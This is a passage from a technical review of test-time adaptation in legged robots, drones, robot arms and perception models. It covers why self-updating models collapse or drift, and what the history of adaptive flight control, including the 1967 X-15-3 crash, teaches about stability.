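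These gains may have been easier to achieve because the source policy was trained on flat ground without randomised conditions, so it had never had to cope with a load or a slope. Varying the conditions during training is a standard way to make a walking policy more robust. On rocky ground, TEMPO also improved a policy trained that way, but most of the experiments compare adaptation with a frozen policy that had little preparation.

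The researchers also checked for forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as a model adapts. They kept increasing the load on the simulated Go2 while the policy adapted, then removed the load and stopped the updates. The adapted policy immediately earned as much reward on flat ground as the original. This is reassuring about ordinary walking, but the policy could have lost a reaction it seldom needs, such as catching itself after a push, without this showing in its average reward on flat ground.

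Keeping the adapted policy close to the one that had been tested removed most of the benefit of adaptation. With 4 kg on the calf, the frozen policy earned a reward of 15.3, and a critic-only version of the adaptation method earned 16.8. Adding a gradually increasing penalty for departing from the source policy lowered the adapted policy's reward to 15.6.

### The trial on a real Go2

In the hardware trial, the robot carried weights of 3 kg and 2 kg on its two left calves. It adapted for four minutes, using one core of its own processor. It took 50 control steps a second, so it made fewer than 100 updates if the update interval was the same as in simulation.

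They then compared the original and adapted policies on five commands, with five three-second trials of each. At every control step the robot earned

r = exp(−‖v_commanded − v_actual‖²),

which is 1 when its velocity matches the command exactly. The maximum for a trial is therefore 150. Every command contributed to the rise in the mean score from 89.8 to 98.7. The largest gain was in walking backwards at 0.5 metres per second, from 98.7 to 113.5, and the smallest was in walking forwards at the same speed, from 93.2 to 95.2.

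These scores are hard to interpret. As published, the formula would give a motionless robot 117 points for a command of 0.5 metres per second, 92 for 0.7, and an average of 102 across the five commands, which is more than the adapted robot scored. The formula probably leaves out a scaling factor that makes errors count for more, and readers can't convert the gain into a speed error without it.

The trial still shows that a robot can update its whole walking policy on board and follow commands better afterwards. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the scored trials covered only 75 seconds of walking per policy and all the adapted results came from a single four-minute session. That is too little to estimate how often adaptation would go badly. Fall rate also matters, since a robot could follow its commanded speed more closely and still fall more often. Alfarra and colleagues list fall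 rate as a possible measure of performance, but they don't report whether the robot fell, either in their main results or in their appendices.

### Drones that adapt in flight

Changing a controller need not mean changing a whole network. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, kept a trained network fixed and adapted only a small set of coefficients that combine its outputs. The controller estimates the force of the wind as

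f̂ = φ(x)â,

where x describes the drone's current motion, φ is the fixed network and â is the set of coefficients. The network learned general patterns of air resistance from 12 minutes of flight in six wind speeds. In use, the software adjusts â according to how far the drone is from its path and how wrong the last force estimate was. It then commands enough thrust to cancel the estimated force.

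O'Connell and colleagues used an adaptive controller with a learned network to fly a 2.6 kg quadrotor around a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. In still air, its mean distance from the intended path was 2.9 cm, compared with 10.8 cm for a conventional controller without fast adaptation. In wind of 43.6 km/h, about twice the fastest in the training data, the errors were 8.7 cm and 21.6 cm. The best conventional adaptive method had an error of 10.1 cm in that wind, so the learned network's improvement was fairly modest. The adaptation ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap, credit-card-sized computer.

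The design draws on adaptive control, an older branch of engineering, and is mathematically guaranteed to be stable under stated assumptions. O'Connell and colleagues warned that adapting a whole network could produce unpredictable outputs and make the aircraft unstable.

Later projects have adapted whole networks in flight. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a real quadrotor that updated a neural model of its motion while carrying 35% extra payload. The quadrotor followed its path better than it did with a non-adaptive controller.

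In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) retrain the drone's policy itself every five seconds. Their system trains small networks to predict the difference between the drone's measured acceleration and the acceleration predicted by a simple physics model. It adds this correction to a simulator, trains the policy there on ten simulated drones for about a second and a half, and then sends the updated policy to the real drone. Ordinary rewards can be used in this training because the simulated drones' exact positions are available. The corrected simulator is the critical proxy here. If the correction is wrong, the policy learns to fly in conditions that differ from the real ones.

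Pan and colleagues also directly compared changing a policy's weights with inferring the conditions. They tested a retrained policy against DATT, a policy with fixed weights that receives a running estimate of the disturbance. The table gives the position error in centimetres in a realistic simulator, with DATT before the slash and the retrained policy after it.

| Task | No disturbance | Small disturbance | Large disturbance |
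|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 1.3 / 1.5 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 23.1 / 10.5 |
| Circle | 5.8 / 16.7 | 4.0 / 13.5 | crash / 34.9 |
| Figure of eight | 7.8 / 6.8 | 8.2 / 4.5 | crash / 13.7 |

The small disturbance was within the range DATT had met in training, and the large one was twice the limit of that range. Under the small disturbance, the fixed policy was competitive with the retrained one and much better on the circle. Under the large disturbance, the fixed policy crashed on both moving tasks, while the retrained one kept flying.

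The comparison leaves out the time before adaptation takes effect. Pan and colleagues measured tracking error over the last ten seconds of a one-minute flight, after several policy updates. Until the first update, the drone flies with the original policy, which was off by about 1.2 metres when hovering in the large disturbance. The drone needs ten or fifteen seconds to adapt, and it might not have that long near a wall or a person.

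On real drones, the method reduced errors within two or three updates. One drone flew in wind from a fan while carrying a stand that raised its mass from 190 g to 260 g. The tests relied on a desktop workstation for computing and a motion-capture system for the drone's position, neither of which would be available on an outdoor flight.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the banana on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Success here depends on finishing a task, which gives an adapting system little feedback until the end. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, used a separate pretrained model to estimate progress, p, from 0 to 1. The reward for each action is the change in that estimate,

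r_t = p_t − p_{t−1},

so moving the banana away from the plate should earn a negative reward. The software then adjusts a small set of added weights to make actions with positive rewards more likely.

Average gains in simulation ranged from about one to four percentage points. For OpenVLA, a widely used open model, success on tasks with altered positions rose from 36.4% to 39.8%. Updating every eight steps worked best. Updating after every step made OpenVLA do slightly worse than the frozen model on all three tasks the researchers checked. They also reported improvements on nine tasks with a real Franka arm, but with only ten trials per task, one extra success raises a task's success rate by ten percentage points.

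Updates that help one task can hurt another. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) kept a VLA frozen and adapted only a learned prompt, a block of numbers that steers the model. Across four simulated tasks, the model succeeded 64.1% of the time without adaptation, 63.3% with one prompt adapted on all four tasks together, and 66.1% with a separate prompt for each task.

Larger gains have come from leaving the VLA unchanged and correcting how the arm carries out its plan. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes that a camera can't detect, such as a weak joint or a heavy object. After each short burst of movement, a model of the original robot calculates which commands would have produced the observed motion. If the arm was commanded to move 10 cm but moved only 5 cm, the model calculates a 5 cm command, which suggests that the arm now responds at half strength. The software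 then roughly doubles the next commands.

RoboAda compares this explanation with two others: that the robot is unchanged, and that its response depends on its current state, as when it picks up a load. An explanation gains weight only if it correctly predicts new movements, so random jitter should not cause a large correction. Average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9% in simulation across five frozen policies and eleven physical changes.

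Zhang and colleagues also ran seven other adaptation methods on a robot with nothing wrong with it. All seven lowered success by more than five percentage points relative to the frozen policy, while RoboAda did not. Six of the seven adjust an auxiliary model by gradient steps. The seventh, an RMA-style method, takes no gradient steps, so keeping the weights fixed does not guarantee that adaptation is harmless. An estimator can detect a change that has not happened, and the policy will then compensate for it.

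*VLRLA* (2026) also keeps its parameters fixed. It gives the model a record of its earlier attempts and their rewards, which improved manipulation by real robots.

### What developers can test before release

A controller that infers conditions has the same weights in release tests as in use. Developers can also feed the policy deliberately wrong estimates of those conditions to see how it reacts.

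The training range alone does not show where such a controller will fail. DATT crashed at twice its training limit, whereas RMA carried twice its maximum training load. TEMPO's gain over an RMA-type controller is hard to judge because Alfarra and colleagues trained that controller with torso loads of no more than 1 kg and tested it with 5 to 10 kg. A wider training range might have produced part of this gain without changing any network weights during use. However, Pan and colleagues found that DATT learned more slowly and earned lower rewards when they widened its training range.

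Neural-Fly's developers could test more than the controller as it was before adapting, because only a few coefficients change and they affect the force estimate linearly. An engineer can set limits on these coefficients and examine the controller's behaviour at those limits. TEMPO can change every weight in the policy, and no test programme could cover all the combinations. Developers can instead test the update procedure by running it on many simulated robots and counting how many fall with their updated policies. That gives a failure rate for the simulated conditions, but a particular robot in use will still arrive at a new policy that has not itself been tested.

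The adapted policy itself can also be tested if adaptation stops before the robot goes to work. In *Verify, Act, Distill*, Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto (2026) let a simulated arm attempt each task ten times, used the successful attempts to update a small set of added weights once, and then froze them. Average success rose from 54.1% to 70.6%. The method requires feedback on which attempts succeeded, which is more than TEMPO needs. Of the 40 tasks, 34 improved and five got worse. A test after the update could have identified those five, and the original weights could then have been restored for them. A warehouse robot with a new gripper could adapt and be tested this way in a fenced-off area, but a drone that meets a sudden gust has no time for a test.

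## Why can adaptation make a working model worse?

Tent made the BEVFormer detector worse in low light, and seven adaptation methods made a healthy robot arm less successful. Such results can occur without a software bug, because an update can improve its proxy objective as intended and still lower accuracy.

### How a wrong answer gains confidence

Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 60% to "car" when the object is really a pedestrian. With z = log(p/(1 − p)), the entropy update follows the slope dH/dz = −z p(1 − p). Here z is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so

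dH/dz = −0.405 × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.097.

A downhill step of size 1 raises z to 0.503, which is a probability of 62%. Nine more steps on the same image raise the probability to 90%. Entropy has halved, from 0.67 to 0.33, which is a clear improvement by the proxy measure, but the probability of the right answer has dropped from 40% to 10%.

The same calculation would have helped if the object had been a car. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) states that adaptation without labels depends on the accuracy and diversity of the feedback a model generates for itself. Many methods use the model's own answers as labels, called pseudo-labels, and can reinforce its mistakes in a similar way.

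Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed a case simple enough for a proof. Their classifier sorts numbers into two groups, one centred at 0 and the other at 2, and keeps re-estimating each centre from the numbers it has just assigned to that group. It stayed accurate without interference. When the researchers flipped 10% of its correct "upper" labels to "lower" at every step, those numbers pulled the lower group's estimated centre upwards. The classifier then mislabelled more of the upper group, which moved the centre further, until it assigned every number to one group.

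Let d be the distance from the lower group's estimated centre to the upper group's true centre, which is 2 at the start. Let ε be the share of numbers labelled "lower" that really belong to the upper group. The proof implies that d shrinks whenever

d > 2(1 − ε).

If ε stayed at 10%, this would guarantee movement only until d reached 1.8. The process goes further because each movement of the centre creates new errors, which raise ε and lower the threshold.

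### One class for everything

A model can also collapse when it starts with every answer right. For example, it might classify a batch of eight cars and two pedestrians correctly, each with 82% confidence, and the update might change only one number, b, which the model adds to every z. A positive z means "car". The cars' gradients raise b and the pedestrians' lower it, but there are four times as many cars, so with a step size of 1, the first step raises b by 0.13. After 13 steps, the model labels all ten objects as cars.

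Real networks have many more parameters to adjust, which can keep the classes apart for longer. But if a model assigns every input to the same class with complete confidence, its predictions have zero entropy, so collapse fully minimizes the entropy objective.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* when they ran Tent on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five severities. The model remained stable under moderate noise, but under the most severe noise its predictions gradually converged on a single class. The size of the gradient suddenly jumped and then fell almost to zero, so the collapsed model had hardly any training signal to help it recover.

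Collapse can also be partial. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tests, a method called RoTTA eventually labelled almost every animal "deer" and used "airplane" for vehicles. The merged classes tended to be ones the source model already represented similarly. If the same pattern holds in driving, a model would be more likely to merge cyclists with pedestrians than with lorries, but this is an inference from tests on small photographs.

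### Small and one-sided batches

Batch normalisation adds a problem that does not depend on gradients. Suppose an internal signal is 5 when an image contains a pedestrian and 1 when it does not, and its average in training was 2. Subtracting this stored average leaves +3 when a pedestrian is present. But if adaptation recomputes the average from a batch in which every image contains a pedestrian, the average becomes 5 and the subtraction leaves 0, so the signal no longer indicates a pedestrian.

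Niu and colleagues tested three difficult conditions: one image at a time, images sorted by class, and all 15 corruptions mixed together. They compared batch normalisation with layer and group normalisation, which both compute their statistics from a single image. The table gives average accuracy at the highest severity, with Tent's result before the slash and the result of their own method, SAR, after it. They applied SAR only to the networks with layer or group normalisation.

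| Network | Unadapted | One image at a time | Sorted by class | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 18.0% | 0.1% / – | 2.1% / – | 2.3% / – |
| Group normalisation | 30.6% | 21.5% / 34.5% | 22.0% / 37.2% | 13.4% / 38.3% |
| Layer normalisation | 29.9% | 47.7% / 56.3% | 47.3% / 58.0% | 16.5% / 57.1% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve 0.1% accuracy. The network with layer normalisation, which many recent driving models use, was much safer, but its average results were good despite some failures. On snowy images sorted by class, Tent lowered its accuracy from 15.8% to 7.7%.

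SAR addresses the jump in the gradient. It skips images with high entropy, which tend to produce large or unreliable gradients. For the rest, it minimises

max E(x; θ + δ) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ,

the highest entropy E that any small disturbance δ to the parameters θ could produce. This moves the model towards regions where one bad update makes little difference. SAR also restores the original parameters if the average entropy becomes suspiciously low. It beat the unadapted model on average in all six comparisons, but not on every corruption. When the group-normalisation network received foggy images one at a time, its accuracy was 33.6% without adaptation, 1.4% with Tent and 25.7% with SAR.

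Newer methods vary in how large a batch they need. *The Golden Subspace* (2026) recommends at least 16 to 32 images per batch, though it reports reasonable results with four. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports almost no loss of accuracy with small batches. On a set of drawings and other renditions, its method was 43.53% accurate with single images and 43.59% with batches of 64, compared with 41.83% without adaptation.

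A larger batch also gives less protection in a car than in a benchmark. At ten frames a second, a camera takes 3.2 seconds to fill a batch of 32. At 100 km/h the car covers about 90 metres in that time, and most of the frames show the same few objects.

Adaptation can fail from the start when the data are correlated. Hoang and colleagues fed CIFAR-10-C images to several methods in an order that let a few classes dominate each batch. The unadapted model got 43.5% wrong. In the first pass through the data, EATA got 81.6% wrong and CoTTA, another established method, got 82.2% wrong. RoTTA, which keeps a memory balanced across classes, got 24.6% wrong. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) warns that changes in how often each class appears can also cause collapse and amplify bias in models that match images with text, and it lists autonomous navigation among the uses that need careful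 monitoring.

### Errors that build up over long runs

RoTTA's early gains disappeared when Hoang and colleagues repeated the same sequence of corruptions 20 times, much as a fixed camera sees the same changes in lighting every day. Its error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 46.2% on the seventh, when it became worse than the unadapted model, and to 70.3% on the twentieth. TRIBE, a stronger method, took longer to fail. On ImageNet-C, its error was 79.8% on the tenth pass, still below the unadapted model's 82.0%, but it reached 96.5% on the twelfth, so a test of only ten passes would have missed the collapse.

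*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) also found that the tests researchers had been using could miss a later loss of accuracy because they were too short. It used streams of 7.5 million images, equivalent to almost three days of video at 30 frames a second, in which one corruption gradually gives way to another, as fog might turn to rain. All but one of the leading methods tested eventually became less accurate than a model that never adapts. ETA, a version of EATA without its penalty for moving away from the source model, scored 43.8% on an established benchmark a tenth as long, where the unadapted model scored 18.0%. On a longer stream of similar difficulty, ETA scored 1.1% and the unadapted model 17.3%.

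Refreshing only the normalisation statistics scored 27.9% on that longer stream. This method carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so its errors cannot accumulate. EATA was the exception among the leading methods, with 35.4%, but on a transformer it too scored lower than the unadapted model, with 38.5% against 42.0%.

Driving experiments have not yet run long enough to reveal a failure that takes hours to develop. P²-TTA's runs, for example, lasted 20 seconds.

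Teacher–student averaging, which P²-TTA also uses, was supposed to prevent such failures. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that it mostly delays them. After n updates, the teacher's parameters are

θ*_n = β^n θ_source + (1 − β) Σ β^(n−i) θ_i,

where θ_i is the student after update i and β sets how slowly the teacher changes. With the common value of 0.999, the source model's direct share of this average is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from past students and includes their mistakes. In many methods the student then learns from the teacher's answers, so the mistakes return to the student.

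The researchers compared a teacher model whose weights changed during adaptation with one that kept the source model's weights. In one experiment, the student learned to agree with the teacher across altered copies of each image. The unadapted model's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 18.0%. With the changing teacher, the student's accuracy was 27.3% over one pass of the dataset but averaged 7.9% over 20 passes. With the fixed teacher, it was 28.8% over one pass and averaged 31.3% over 20. Because the fixed teacher's weights never changed, it could not degrade and give the student worse labels.

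A fixed teacher also limits how much the model can learn. CoTTA averaged 52.8% over 20 passes with its usual moving teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. A teacher that moved more slowly than the usual one also beat the fixed teacher over 20 passes, but had fallen well below it by pass 100. The better choice depends on how long the system will run, which a vehicle's designer may not know.

Hoang and colleagues' own method, PeTTA, varies the restraint instead. The software measures how far the model's internal representation of each class has moved from the source model's and converts this into a number, g, between 0 and 1. It then sets

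λ = gλ_0 and α = (1 − g)α_0,

where λ is the strength of the pull towards the source parameters and α is the size of the update. As the model moves away, the pull grows and the updates shrink. PeTTA also trains the model to keep its predictions close to the source model's.

On ImageNet-C, PeTTA's error fell from 65.3% on the first pass to 60.2% on the twentieth. Adding a penalty of constant strength reduced the average error only from 93.4% to 92.9%. However, PeTTA needs statistics from the source data, and its designers say that no such penalty can guarantee that errors will not accumulate. Aircraft engineers had dealt with a related problem, parameter drift, decades earlier.

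### Forgetting

A model trained on clear images that adapts to fog may perform worse once the fog lifts. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), which introduced EATA, warned that optimising only for shifted data can severely reduce accuracy on data like those in training. The same parameters process foggy and clear images, and while the model adapts in fog, it receives no clear images to correct changes that reduce its accuracy on them.

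Average accuracy can hide this loss. Suppose a source model classifies 60 of 100 images correctly and an adapted model classifies 70 correctly, but only 50 of those images are the same. The adapted model is more accurate overall, but it fails on ten images that the source model got right. The rate of such reversals is called the negative flip rate. Sójka and colleagues found that this rate rose in most of their long tests with moving teachers and stayed level in those with fixed teachers. It kept rising even for CoTTA on ImageNet-C, where CoTTA's average accuracy was almost three times that of the unadapted model.

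Those images matter to a safety engineer, even though there are only ten, because they may include situations that the developers tested before release and expected the model to handle.

### Step sizes that need labels

In the pedestrian example at the start, a step size of 10 would have raised the probability of the wrong answer from 60% to 80% in one update. A very small step would have little effect, good or bad. Finding a suitable step size normally requires checking the results against correct answers, which an adapting model does not have.

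A badly chosen learning rate can greatly reduce accuracy. In Sójka and colleagues' long test on CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA's accuracy was 56.0% with its usual learning rate and 10.3% with one ten times higher, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Using a fixed teacher raised these figures to 68.3% and 51.9%, but the second was still below the unadapted model's 56.5%.

Researchers have proposed rules for choosing an adaptation method's settings without labels. According to *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), methods tuned this way can perform much worse than methods tuned with labels, and their ranking can change. The method that ranks best in a published comparison tuned with labels may therefore be the wrong choice for a system that will have no labels.

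Better tuning would not prevent every failure, because some combinations of model, method and distribution shift have no good setting. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods on a common benchmark and still found failures when labels were used to choose the settings.

### When the source model is a poor anchor

Fixed teachers and penalties for moving away both use the source model as an anchor, which makes sense while that model still works reasonably well. Under a severe shift, it may not. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) examined a source model that was 76% accurate on clean photographs but only 1.3% accurate on the hardest version of Press and colleagues' streams. An existing method, ROID, kept pulling the adapted model's parameters towards that source model at full strength.

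The proposed remedy weakens the pull when the source model is uncertain. The software divides the entropy of the source model's predictions by its maximum, log C for C classes, and multiplies the pull by

R = 1 − H/log C.

On the hardest stream, the source model's entropy was about 74% of the maximum, so R was about 0.26 and the pull dropped to roughly a quarter of its normal strength.

Anchoring to a nearly useless model did less measured harm than one might expect. ROID still reached 13.9% accuracy, about ten times the source model's. The complete new method beat the strongest earlier one by an average of 1.05 percentage points across three levels of difficulty, but the parts that depend on R contributed only about 0.04 points. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately damaged the source model, and the new method's advantage grew from 0.23 to 1.17 points as the damage increased.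 The study shows that an anchor can lose its value without the software detecting it, but provides only modest evidence that the pull toward the anchor does serious damage.

Resetting towards the source model produced a clearer failure. On the hardest stream, a transformer scored 13.4% without adaptation and 24.0% with ROID. Adding regular resets to the source parameters left ROID at 23.5%, but an adaptive rule that chose when to reset and which parameters to reset lowered it to 16.0%. There were only nine runs and their results varied widely, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The adaptive rule slightly helped the other network, whose source model was less accurate, so a weak source model cannot be the whole explanation.

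Entropy also doesn't reveal when a source model is confidently wrong. When the researchers constructed such a model, R stayed high and the pull remained strong. In such conditions, returning to the tested parameters restores a known model that may be unable to drive.

### When behaviour changes the data

A robot can also reinforce its own mistakes because its movements affect the data used for the next update. If a walking robot slips and an update shortens its stride, almost all its new observations will come from short steps, and further updates will fit the policy to them. The robot may then get worse at its normal stride, which it no longer practises. Similarly, a car that brakes for a pedestrian who is not there spends longer observing the scene that caused the error.

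Image experiments have shown that a model's errors can feed back into its adaptation through the labels it generates, and that a one-sided stream of data can ruin the model. A robot's actions also affect what it observes. These effects may combine to make adaptation less stable in robots, but this is an inference.

The loop could also limit the damage, because a robot that slows down after slipping may collect easier data and regain its balance. The loop was present when TEMPO adapted a real Go2 for four minutes and when P²-TTA steered simulated cars in Bench2Drive. Adaptation helped on average in both cases, but neither experiment measured the loop's effect separately.

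To test whether a robot's changed behaviour makes its updates worse, researchers could give two robots the same policy and update rule. One would learn from its own movements, and the other from a recording made by a robot with a frozen policy. If the first deteriorated faster under the same conditions, that would be evidence that changed behaviour was the cause.

### Hostile input

Someone may also supply misleading data on purpose. A frozen model with stored statistics processes each image separately, so a manipulated image affects only its own prediction. Adaptation removes this separation because the images in a batch can share statistics and contribute to the same update. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), Wu and colleagues showed that a few manipulated samples in a batch can change the predictions for harmless ones. They described designers as facing "utility-security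 tradeoffs".

Even when a system processes images one at a time instead of in batches, an image can affect later predictions by changing the model's parameters. If the system keeps its updates, the damage can outlast the image that caused it. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) covers attacks of this kind. Vehicles are exposed to them because their cameras record public places, where the operator cannot control what appears.

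Researchers have since developed defences such as MedBN, which *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) lists among earlier work on robust adaptation. MedBN replaces the mean in batch normalisation with the median, because a few extreme values shift the median far less. This protects the shared statistics, but a hostile image could still influence a gradient update. A brief search found no measurements of how well such defences work on a robot or vehicle.

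## What did earlier adaptive flight control teach about stability?

Engineers have flown self-tuning controllers since the 1950s, because a setting that steadies an aircraft in dense air can be much too weak near the edge of space. One of these controllers contributed to a fatal crash in 1967. Theorists later showed that a self-tuning controller can work well for hours and then become unstable. They also found remedies, but the guarantees these offer depend on knowing a good deal about the aircraft.

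### Controllers that retune themselves

Many adaptive controllers compare the aircraft with a reference model, a simple formula for the response the designer wants. The difference between the two is the tracking error, e. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an early version from 1958, the MIT rule, which adjusts a control parameter θ according to

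θ′ = −k e ∂e/∂θ.

The prime means "rate of change over time", and k sets the speed of adjustment. Tent and the MIT rule both use gradient descent, but the MIT rule applies it to an error that instruments can measure. The rule could still make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the error.

The X-15 rocket plane dropped from a B-52 at about 14 km, climbed as high as 108 km and glided home. This was a severe test for adaptive controllers because the plane's tail surfaces had almost no effect at the top of the flight and a powerful effect minutes later. Two of the three X-15s had conventional controllers. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, which adjusted its own gain, meaning how far it moved the tail for a given error in the aircraft's rotation.

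The MH-96 adjusted its gain without measuring the air around it. The controller raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, according to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971). A "gain changer" monitored the strength of the oscillation and lowered the gain when the oscillation passed a preset level.

This worked well for most of 65 flights. Designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the controller still worked when engineers fitted a distorted tail surface. Pilots rated it clearly above the conventional system in thin air and about the same elsewhere.

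However, the tremor was an imperfect proxy for stability, so the gain changer could set the gain too low or too high. Electrical noise resembled the tremor, so the gain fell when it should have stayed high. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide a real tremor, so the gain rose when it should have fallen. Slack in the mechanical linkage also delayed the tremor during re-entry, so the gain stayed at its maximum while the thickening air made the tail more effective.

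The tail surfaces could move at no more than 26 degrees a second. If the gain was too high, they could not keep up with the commands, and the delay contributed to a self-sustaining oscillation. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in one axis could remove control of the other. NASA records two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

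### The loss of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to 266,000 feet, about 81 km. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, an electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls. Adams then rocked the wings for an experiment, but the movement became two or three times larger than planned. The nose drifted off course, and on the way down the aircraft entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Controllers on the ground had no display of the aircraft's heading and told Adams that he was in good shape.

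The aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, with a good chance of recovery. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, and the gain changer failed to reduce the gain as the air thickened. The oscillation began seven seconds after the spin ended, and the aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, according to a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr). Adams died in the accident, which *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

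NASA's accounts agree that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they differ on how Adams entered a spin. The accident board blamed distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and said the cockpit instruments worked accurately. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the equipment and the ground crew. Arcing in an experimental probe, which nobody had required its owners to test in flight-like conditions, disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight-data computer and the instruments, and Adams had no backup source of reliable data at that altitude. Their reanalysis found no evidence that disorientation affected the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. It also concluded that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, a step he apparently forgot under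 an extreme workload.

A caption on Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". That explanation omits the probe, the displays and the decision to continue the flight.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight to test whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. With a reconstruction of the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off course, spun and dived, much as the real one had. It survived the same failure and completed its flight when they used a newer controller.

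One simulation study concluded that a modern design would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely, but a single simulated failure can't support that conclusion. The 80% loss it simulated was an assumption, chosen without access to recorded flight data. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, so it never reached the situation in which the real oscillation began. Its model limited how far the tail surfaces could move, but the paper describes no limit on how fast they could move. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) later used reconstructed flight data and emphasized combined failures in the electrical power, flight control and instruments. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) was more cautious, saying that the controller and aircraft "might have led"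 to the instability.

### A gain that can only rise

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. From the 1960s, theorists designed adaptive laws around such proofs, and the simplest of these laws also shows what the proofs left out. Let x be an aircraft's deviation from its intended attitude, with

x′ = ax + u + d.

Here a is positive, so a deviation grows if nothing corrects it. The control is u, and d is an outside disturbance. The controller applies u = −kx and adjusts its gain by

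k′ = γx²,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Because x² is never negative, the gain can rise but never fall.

Without a disturbance, this is harmless. The deviation follows x′ = (a − k)x, so the gain climbs until it exceeds a, the deviation dies away, and the gain stops. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that cannot increase. Choose any constant k* larger than a and let

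V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

Substituting the two laws gives V′ = (a − k*)x², which is never positive, so neither x nor k can run away.

A constant disturbance adds a term, giving V′ = (a − k*)x² + xd. This can be positive when x is small, and the proof fails. The gain now has no resting place. To stop rising it would need x to reach zero and stay there, but at x = 0 the disturbance pushes the aircraft away again. Once k is well above a, the deviation settles near d/(k − a), so

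k′ ≈ γd²/(k − a)², and therefore k ≈ a + (3γd²t)^(1/3).

With a = 1, γ = 1, d = 0.1 and time in seconds, the gain reaches about 5.8 after an hour and 11.3 after ten hours. Between those times the deviation falls from 0.021 to 0.010, so an engineer watching only the deviation would think the controller was getting better.

In this equation a high gain does no harm, but a real aircraft's actuators take time to respond. Suppose the designer left out two successive lags in the command path, each a tenth of a second. A standard stability test shows that the loop then becomes unstable when the gain k exceeds 16.2. At the rate above, k reaches that value after about 32 hours. The time is proportional to 1/d², so a disturbance ten times larger would cause instability in about 20 minutes, while a smaller one would take longer but still cause it.

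### Rohrs's counterexample

By about 1980, theorists had stability proofs for much more general adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983) that these controllers had the same weakness. The proofs assumed that the designer knew a limit on the system's complexity and certain features of its response. No physical system meets those assumptions exactly, because every model is inaccurate at high frequencies.

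Their example was a system that the designer believes to be 2/(s + 1), in the notation engineers use for how a system responds at different frequencies. The real system is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

where the second factor is a fast, well-damped response that a designer might reasonably ignore. The controller adjusts two gains: K, which multiplies the measured output, and k_r, which multiplies the command. Under the designer's model, the ideal values are K = 1 and k_r = 1.5. The real loop becomes unstable when K exceeds about 17, which looks like a generous margin.

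Rohrs and colleagues used up that margin in simulation with a constant command of 2.0 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t. The output seemed to settle into a small, steady ripple, while K kept drifting until the loop went unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. The loop failed faster when the command itself contained a wave at 16.1 radians a second (about 2.6 cycles a second), because the ignored dynamics delayed the response by half a cycle and corrections started to reinforce the error.

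The constant command helps to explain the drift. In steady conditions, the output matches the reference model whenever 2k_r = 1 + 2K. The ideal pair satisfies this equation, but so does K = 17 with k_r = 17.5. Under a constant command, all pairs on this line give the same steady output, so a disturbance can push the gains along it with hardly any visible effect on the output.

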